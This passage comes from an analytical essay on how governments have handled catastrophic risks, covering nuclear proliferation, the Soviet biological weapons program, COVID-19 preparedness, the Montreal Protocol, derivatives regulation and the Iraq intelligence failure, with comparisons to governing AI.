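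Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the clearest success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most other countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and allow inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

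The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned that many more might acquire them partly to win support for a test ban, and many of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb. Others relied on American protection. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and so accepted some risk of a nuclear war on their behalf. When South Korea began a secret weapons program in the 1970s, the United States pressed it to stop by warning that the alliance was at risk.

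These commitments cost far more than inspections, on which the International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year. Attacks on nuclear sites can destroy buildings but leave governments knowing less about what remains. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better-hidden program. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

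### Learned restraint or a lucky gamble

An optimist could say that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened governments into learning to manage nuclear weapons more safely. They added locks to weapons, improved communications and eventually cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. A pessimist could reply that they accepted a continuing risk of catastrophe and have survived it so far. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened long after leaders had supposedly learned their lesson, and both the United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes.

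Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly risk in 2008 by dividing the path to war into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 6 percent a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and the chance that this would grow into full-scale war at 10 to 50 percent as well. Multiplying the steps gives:

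0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

That is a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, or roughly 2 to 39 percent over a century. The first two steps are based on very few events and the last two on judgment. The estimate also leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm in calm times.

The long peace does not show which end of the range is right. If the annual risk had been 0.02 percent in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding war would have been 98 percent. At 0.5 percent a year it would have been 68 percent, so the peace is only slight evidence for the lower figure. At 2 percent a year it would have been 21 percent, so a risk that high is less likely but not ruled out.

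The two readings are compatible. Leaders became very reluctant to start a nuclear war deliberately, and the long record of nuclear states losing wars without using their nuclear weapons is good evidence of that. They did much less about the danger of starting one by accident or through a crisis they could not control. Reducing that danger further would have meant giving up military advantages, such as the ability to launch quickly.

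### After New START

Some of the agreements have since lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused.

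China's arsenal is growing quickly and may reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. But the United States and Russia each have about 4,000 (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), and China has little reason to accept limits while it is so far behind. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946.

The United States and Russia agreed in February that they needed to hold arms control talks promptly. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi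 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

Such declarations can be useful. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping lead to major arms treaties in 1987 and 1991. Those treaties also took years of negotiation between two countries with arsenals of similar size.

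### How AI differs

Restraint will probably be harder with AI. Governments owned the early nuclear programs, so Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with an order, and no company would have lost a market. Private companies lead AI development and have customers and investors to satisfy. Zaidi and Dafoe expected these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments did. A government that restrained them would give up economic growth and medical advances as well as weapons.

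Every nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialized plants that inspectors can watch. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced computer chip. Few companies can make these chips, but companies already use millions of them for ordinary business. This is a serious difficulty for proposed AI treaties, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary computing without exposing companies' secrets. Anyone with a finished model's weights can also copy them easily.

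Once a nuclear power has enough weapons to destroy an attacker even after a first strike, more weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a state. The dangers of AI are also harder to picture than those of nuclear weapons, which had already destroyed two cities. Other conditions are more favorable to controlling AI. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another, and had less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

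The pace of change may matter most. The atomic scientists expected a lead measured in years, and the false belief in a missile gap lasted about four years before better intelligence corrected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect twenty-five years after Hiroshima. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so a government that took as long to correct a false estimate or negotiate a limit would be dealing with technology that had changed many times in the meantime.

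## The record on biological weapons and pandemics

Biological weapons are harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Satellites could photograph Soviet missiles, and a hydrogen bomb test was hard to hide, but a plant that makes vaccines can also make anthrax. Biological weapons therefore test whether governments hold back when their rivals cannot check. Pandemics test foresight and capacity, since officials had expected one for years before COVID-19.

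### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American program had just reached fruition after 25 years. The renunciation is therefore a better example of restraint than many of the cases Maas collected, in which the abandoned technology had disappointed.

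Still, Nixon gave up little that he wanted. Biological weapons acted slowly, depended on the wind and might infect friendly troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon was also under pressure from a public angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about the deaths of thousands of sheep near an Army nerve gas test in Utah in 1968.

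Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text between them and deleted the British draft's ban on research and its right to inspect sites. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no routine way to check whether they comply.

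### The secret Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program. By Leitenberg's count, the program came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. Plants held in reserve could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the program as by far the largest any country has undertaken.

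American deception may have made the Soviet program larger. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, and after Nixon's announcement they told it that the American program was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it. In a 2012 history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that a false belief in an American program may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both conclusions may be right, since a government already determined to cheat could still have made more anthrax because it thought its rival was cheating too.

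In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. When Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several independent specialists found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Some of them reached the city in 1992 and published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

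Meselson and colleagues used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of families who had received compensation to identify 66 people who died and 11 who survived. For 66 of these 77 patients, they knew both home and workplace and could map where each had probably been during the first days of April. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometers long that began at a military microbiology facility. Livestock died along the same line as far as 50 kilometers away. In the few days when the victims could have inhaled the spores, the wind blew along that line only on Monday, April 2. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility. The evidence is very strong, but it took 13 years and a change of regime before they could collect it.

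The program also outlasted leaders who had promised to end it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and over the next two years American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the program as many as 15 times. Gorbachev knew about it but denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, then let the talks collapse. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The Russian government says it has no biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, but the US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive program. A head of government who wants to show restraint must therefore be able to control his own officials,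 a capacity Yeltsin either lacked or did not try to use.

American restraint survived the Soviet violation because Nixon had decided that the country was better off without the weapons whatever anyone else did. A government that would give up a weapon only if its rival did the same is in a much weaker position without inspections, because it cannot rely on a promise and may wrongly suspect an honest rival. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and defense secrets. The convention now has 189 members and still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

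### Rules on dangerous research

Governments also pay for peaceful experiments that could start a pandemic by accident. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, revealed they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, say it helps scientists recognize dangerous strains and design vaccines. Critics think the knowledge is not worth the risk of an escape.

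After several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of this work in October 2014. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, which ended the pause for the department (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The procedure covered few projects.

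A broader policy followed in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus, and that scientists who worried about hindering useful research were also largely optimistic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work in the meantime.

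The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by making a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist a vaccine. If a project might have such a result, an independent board must review it first. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

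The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to such research would require a new law or regulation. It also exempts most work done purely on computers, including the design of new pathogens. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Under the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency paused in 2025 stay paused until it sets its own requirements.

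The long suspension disrupted research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained in 2025 that officials had stopped tuberculosis experiments of a kind researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. The society thinks the new definitions are still too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive.

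Verification is easier here than it was with Soviet weapons, because the government funds the research and can ask what the money is for. But in 12 years the United States has not decided which experiments to forgo. It has sometimes stopped useful work while leaving dangerous work legal when it is privately funded.

### Exercises that found the gaps

In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need for a way to expand care for the elderly when hospitals filled up. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, the government had fully acted on only eight. It had moved some of the responsible staff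 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held earlier in 2016, was closer to the Covid-19 pandemic. It simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and its participants asked for plans on quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. Britain entered 2020 unable to trace contacts on a large scale.

The US health department ran its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019, with 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought back a new influenza virus that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described agencies unsure who was in charge, states that could not get supplies, and too little money to respond. There was hardly time to fix these problems before January 2020, but some were old. The government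 had never replaced most of the tens of millions of respirator masks it gave out from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Congress and successive presidents had other priorities, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters do not reward such spending.

Officials had warnings, and the exercises show that they could find the weaknesses in their preparations at little cost. But the British government had no procedure that forced anyone to act on the findings, and the United States had little time or money to do so.

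### What the British inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on preparedness in July 2024. It concluded that the UK government and the devolved administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had "failed their citizens". Their planning concentrated on influenza and relied on a 2011 strategy that aimed more to cope with a pandemic's effects than to stop its spread. Responsibility was divided among a confusing number of bodies. Scientific advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and ministers did not question their advice enough. The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

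Hallett's second report, in November 2025, examined decisions during the pandemic and summed up the response as "too little, too late". It called February 2020 a lost month. Officials knew by then that the virus was spreading between people and could overwhelm hospitals, but ministers did not treat it as an emergency. Stricter advice on isolation and distancing before March 16 might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Once a lockdown was necessary, imposing it on March 16 instead of March 23 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48 percent of those in the first wave, according to modeling the inquiry relied on.

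That number is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and many were already staying home before March 23. But infections were doubling every few days, so a week's delay was certain to matter a great deal. Missing information explains part of this failure, but it explains little of why ministers delayed again that autumn, when they had better data and could learn from the spring.

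### The country that ranked first

In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit built it from 140 questions, many about whether a country had a given law, plan or laboratory. The average score was 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain second.

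| Country | Rank in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by end of 2020 | By May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | More than 1,000 | More than 3,000 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | More than 1,000 | More than 3,000 |
| Thailand | 6 | About 1 | Under 700 |
| South Korea | 9 | About 18 | Under 700 |
| New Zealand | 35 | About 5 | Under 700 |
| Vietnam | 50 | Under 1 | Under 700 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the index. Rich countries have older populations, and older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19. Rich countries also count deaths more completely. Ledesma, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both factors and found that countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people than expected, although the United States remained a clear exception. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, so independent confirmation would be useful. The index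 had also recorded some American weaknesses, ranking the country 175th for access to health care.

American laboratories were among the best in the world, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test in February 2020, and federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to use their own tests. South Korea found its first case at about the same time as the United States. By mid-March it had tested several times as many people, though its population was less than a sixth as large.

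### Successes

Governments have also had major success against disease. In 1967, when smallpox was infecting at least 10 million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Health workers at first relied on mass vaccination, then learned that they could stop outbreaks faster by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War.

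Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication because it had no animal host, every case produced a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection. The eradication campaign is good evidence that rival governments can cooperate and persist when progress is easy to see, but weaker evidence that they can do so against threats they cannot see. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, yet its military kept the smallpox virus as a weapon.

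Operation Warp Speed shows that a government can also act quickly. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020 and backed six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. Factories began production before trials had finished, and the government bore the cost if a vaccine failed. Regulators authorized vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer took no development money but had a federal order worth $1.95 billion.

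The program missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, and companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by New Year but reached fewer than 3 million, largely because they had planned manufacturing far better than the last step, when overstretched local health departments had to give the injections. But the vaccines still came years sooner than most experts had expected. That speed also owed much to foresight, since government scientists had spent years studying how to make vaccines against coronaviruses. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the number at about 2.5 million through 2024. The true figure is uncertain, but even the lower estimate would make the money an excellent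 investment.

Some countries kept COVID-19 deaths low before any vaccine existed. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and reported seven deaths by the end of 2020. After mishandling a 2015 outbreak of MERS that killed 38 people, South Korea changed its laws so that officials could approve tests in an emergency and trace contacts with phone and credit card records. Both had used the years after a smaller outbreak to prepare.

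Governments could respond well to COVID-19 without experience of a similar outbreak, and having that experience did not guarantee success. New Zealand had no comparable outbreak to learn from but closed its borders and locked down early, which is easier for a remote island country. Hong Kong suffered badly from SARS and contained COVID-19 for two years, then had one of the world's highest death rates in early 2022 because too few old people had been vaccinated. Sweden never ordered a general lockdown. Its reported COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was about ten times Norway's, yet by the end of 2022 its total excess deaths were among the lowest in Europe. A fast response mattered most in the first months, while vaccination and the population's general health mattered more later.

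### Capacity or trust

Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these influences statistically. They compared 169 countries and found fewer deaths per reported case where the World Bank rated the government as more effective and where countries did more testing. This is only weak evidence that state capacity matters, because more testing finds more mild cases, which lowers deaths per case even if it prevents no deaths.

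In a Lancet study of 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) estimated true infections and adjusted for age and other differences. Scores on preparedness indexes were not meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the chance that an infected person would die. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, even more so, where they trusted one another. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 percent. Trust did not clearly predict deaths among those infected.

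Trust may not have caused the lower death rates. Trusting societies also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, and a government that performs well earns trust. Comparing states within one country removes some of these differences. Bollyky and colleagues (2023) found that Covid-19 death rates in American states, adjusted for age and underlying illness, ranged from 147 per 100,000 in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. States where people trusted one another more had lower death rates, as did states with less poverty and more education.

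Capacity and trust probably work together. A government needs laboratories to find out who is infected, but it also needs people who will stay home when asked. The indexes measured capacity far better than trust, and they could not measure whether leaders would use what they had.

### Preparing for the next pandemic

Progress since 2022 has been uneven. Britain ran a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, as the inquiry had recommended. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 that drew about $2 billion in early pledges, but the bank and the WHO had estimated that poorer countries needed $10.5 billion more in international aid every year. Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of alert for pandemics, but the United States rejected the amendments.

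The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Poorer countries do not want to hand over samples and genetic data without a guarantee of getting the vaccines, and richer ones want companies to have anonymous access to the data. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that negotiators asked in 2026 for up to another year. Two more weeks of talks that July also ended without consensus, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

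The United States has undone some of its preparations. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but by mid-2025 the office had no staff. That August, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Pfizer and Moderna had used the same technology in 2020. In January 2026, the country left the WHO.

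## Warnings heeded, ignored and misused: ozone, the 2008 financial crisis and Iraq

British and American officials had good warnings about pandemics and mostly failed to act on them. In 1987, by contrast, governments agreed to restrict a group of very useful chemicals before anyone had proved that they harmed the ozone layer. A decade later American regulators overruled a colleague who asked about a danger that later worsened the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The quality of the warnings explains only part of the difference. The responses also depended on what acting would cost, who would pay and who already had a plan.

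### Ozone: cuts agreed on a theory

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the upper atmosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and CFCs were widely used. *The Montreal Protocol*, a law review article, opens by describing the CFCs a person might encounter in a morning, from the foam in the mattress and egg carton to the coolant in the refrigerator and car.

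American consumers were buying far fewer spray cans before their government acted, so companies had less reason to defend a product that was losing money. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits a congressional staff member, Radford Byerly, with wording that compelled regulators to act while the science was still uncertain. The United States banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers of their own, resisted.

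CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and around 1980 DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their research station was thinning dramatically every spring. American satellites had also recorded the loss, but software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors, and researchers were still checking them. The satellite data then showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) recounts.

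The Antarctic ozone hole made the subject urgent, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates set it aside because nobody had established its cause. Researchers published the decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible only after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten more years. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

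### Why restraint was cheap

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a government acting in time on a scientific warning, and Sinick's 2013 review for MIRI noted that policymakers may have moved fast. But the incentives were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States alone cut its CFCs, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would have been more than six times the cost.

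*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) centers its comparison with climate change on this point. A country that cut its greenhouse gases alone would pay heavily and barely affect the problem. But the United States did not need to trust other countries before cutting CFCs, just as Nixon did not need to trust the Soviet Union before giving up biological weapons.

Industry's position changed too. DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs were becoming less profitable, DuPont had promising alternatives, and international limits would create a market for them. DuPont also faced the threat of American regulation, which would have burdened it but not its foreign rivals.

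Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations had come to dominate ozone policy. The order of events suggests that DuPont shaped the policy but did not control it. In a March 1988 letter, quoted in Greenpeace's critical report *Du Pont*, the company still told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

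The treaty also helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable. After 1987, patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased faster than those on comparable industrial chemicals. A government that waits for a good substitute before acting may therefore wait too long, since companies have little reason to develop one until they expect a ban. But American strawberry growers had no equally good replacement for methyl bromide, a fumigant that also destroys ozone, and the United States kept securing exemptions for more than a decade after the 2005 phase-out deadline.

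The treaty used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Without them, a nonmember could have built CFC factories and sold to members whose own producers had shut down. The treaty barred members from importing CFCs from nonmembers and, later, from buying products that contained them. Staying out therefore meant losing customers, and losing more of them as more countries joined. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay for poorer countries to switch away from CFCs. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could afford this largely because substitutes were available or likely.

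Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, calculated with NASA that the hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

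An old exemption may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators left out chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products because they expected such use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use rose by 163 percent from 2000 to 2024, and that leaks of the chemicals could set recovery back about seven years. Officials could catch this kind of mistake because scientists can measure the gases in the air without relying on what governments and companies report.

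### The derivatives warning

No company stood to gain from heeding Brooksley Born, who in 1996 became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US agency that oversees derivatives trading. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks were making more and more of these contracts privately, outside any exchange, so no regulator knew who owed what to whom. In May 1998 the CFTC published a paper in which it asked whether the private market needed rules on disclosure, reserves and fraud.

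That same day Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected. They argued, with some force, that if the CFTC decided private contracts fell under its law, courts might refuse to enforce existing ones, putting trillions of dollars' worth in doubt. They also feared that business would move to London. Both arguments reflected Greenspan's belief that large banks would watch one another's risks more closely than any official could. Born's agency was much weaker than the three that opposed it.

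Months later, in September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives covering more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. Born told Congress that this was the danger the CFTC had been asking about. Congress responded by barring the agency from issuing new rules for six months. Born left in 1999, and in December 2000 Congress exempted most private derivatives from regulation.

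The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, reported in 2011 that the private derivatives market had grown from contracts covering $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Traders use these sums to calculate payments, and the money at risk is far smaller. But the insurer AIG had used derivatives to guarantee tens of billions of dollars of mortgage investments without setting aside reserves. When housing prices fell, it could not meet its obligations, and the government had to rescue it.

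Born had not predicted the mortgage collapse, and hindsight makes the 1998 paper look more precise than it was. The commission's majority concluded that derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis. Three Republican members put more blame on a worldwide credit bubble, with some justification, since countries with quite different rules also suffered. Interest-rate contracts, the largest part of the market, caused little trouble. Even so, the CFTC had mainly proposed to gather information about the market. The regulators who rejected this gave up a fairly easy chance to learn about the risks early, and Levitt later admitted he could have done better.

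### Rescue without foresight

Once the crisis came, the American government acted forcefully. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the next day the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion under an emergency power that Congress had created in 1932. The House rejected a bank rescue bill on September 29, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised $700 billion version four days later. The rescue program ultimately cost taxpayers only about $31 billion, because banks repaid most of the money. Unemployment still reached 10 percent in 2009.

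In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) treat the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success for governance. Central banks and finance ministries already existed, officials understood how financial panics spread, and emergency powers let them move quickly. New international rules then set how much capital banks must hold. The largest banks now automatically face closer supervision when they pass certain thresholds, so regulators don't have to wait for another crisis to act. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little say in the rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

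Capacity made up for much, but not all, of the missing foresight. Because nobody had collected the information Born asked about, officials had to decide whether to save Lehman and AIG without knowing which other firms would fail with them. Relying on capacity also works only for damage that a government can repair. A central bank can create money to replace lost credit within days, but no agency has an equivalent remedy for an escaped pathogen or a powerful AI system outside its developer's control.

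### Iraq: a plan in search of an occasion

In Iraq the US government took a danger seriously and did itself great harm. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after losing the Gulf War in 1991 it obstructed the inspectors sent to confirm that it had disarmed. In January 1998 a group called the Project for the New American Century urged President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power. Several signers, among them Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, later ran the Pentagon under George W. Bush. Bush did not adopt their policy at first. He had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and his advisers disagreed about Iraq.

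The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. According to the 9/11 Commission, Wolfowitz argued for striking Iraq at a meeting the following weekend. Bush chose to attack Afghanistan first, where the plotters were based, but in November he asked Rumsfeld for a new Iraq war plan. The commission found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in any attack on the United States.

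The threat officials feared was real. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in autumn 2001, and an exercise that June had suggested that a smallpox attack could kill enormous numbers of people. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A 1 percent chance of so great a harm can justify expensive precautions, but Cheney's rule covered only the danger of doing nothing. A decision to go to war also has to weigh the dangers of the war itself and the chance that it will not remove the original threat.

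The intelligence on Iraq was badly wrong. In October 2002 American agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Much of the biological case rested on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who later admitted lying. Specialists at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, but the CIA's contrary view prevailed. UN inspectors returned in November and made more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam had left some doubt about this partly to deter Iran.

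In 2005 a presidential commission examined why so many analysts had erred in the same direction. It found no evidence that politicians had made them change their conclusions, but said they worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. The analysts had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. Officials went further than the analysts, and in 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence did not support the administration's statements about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

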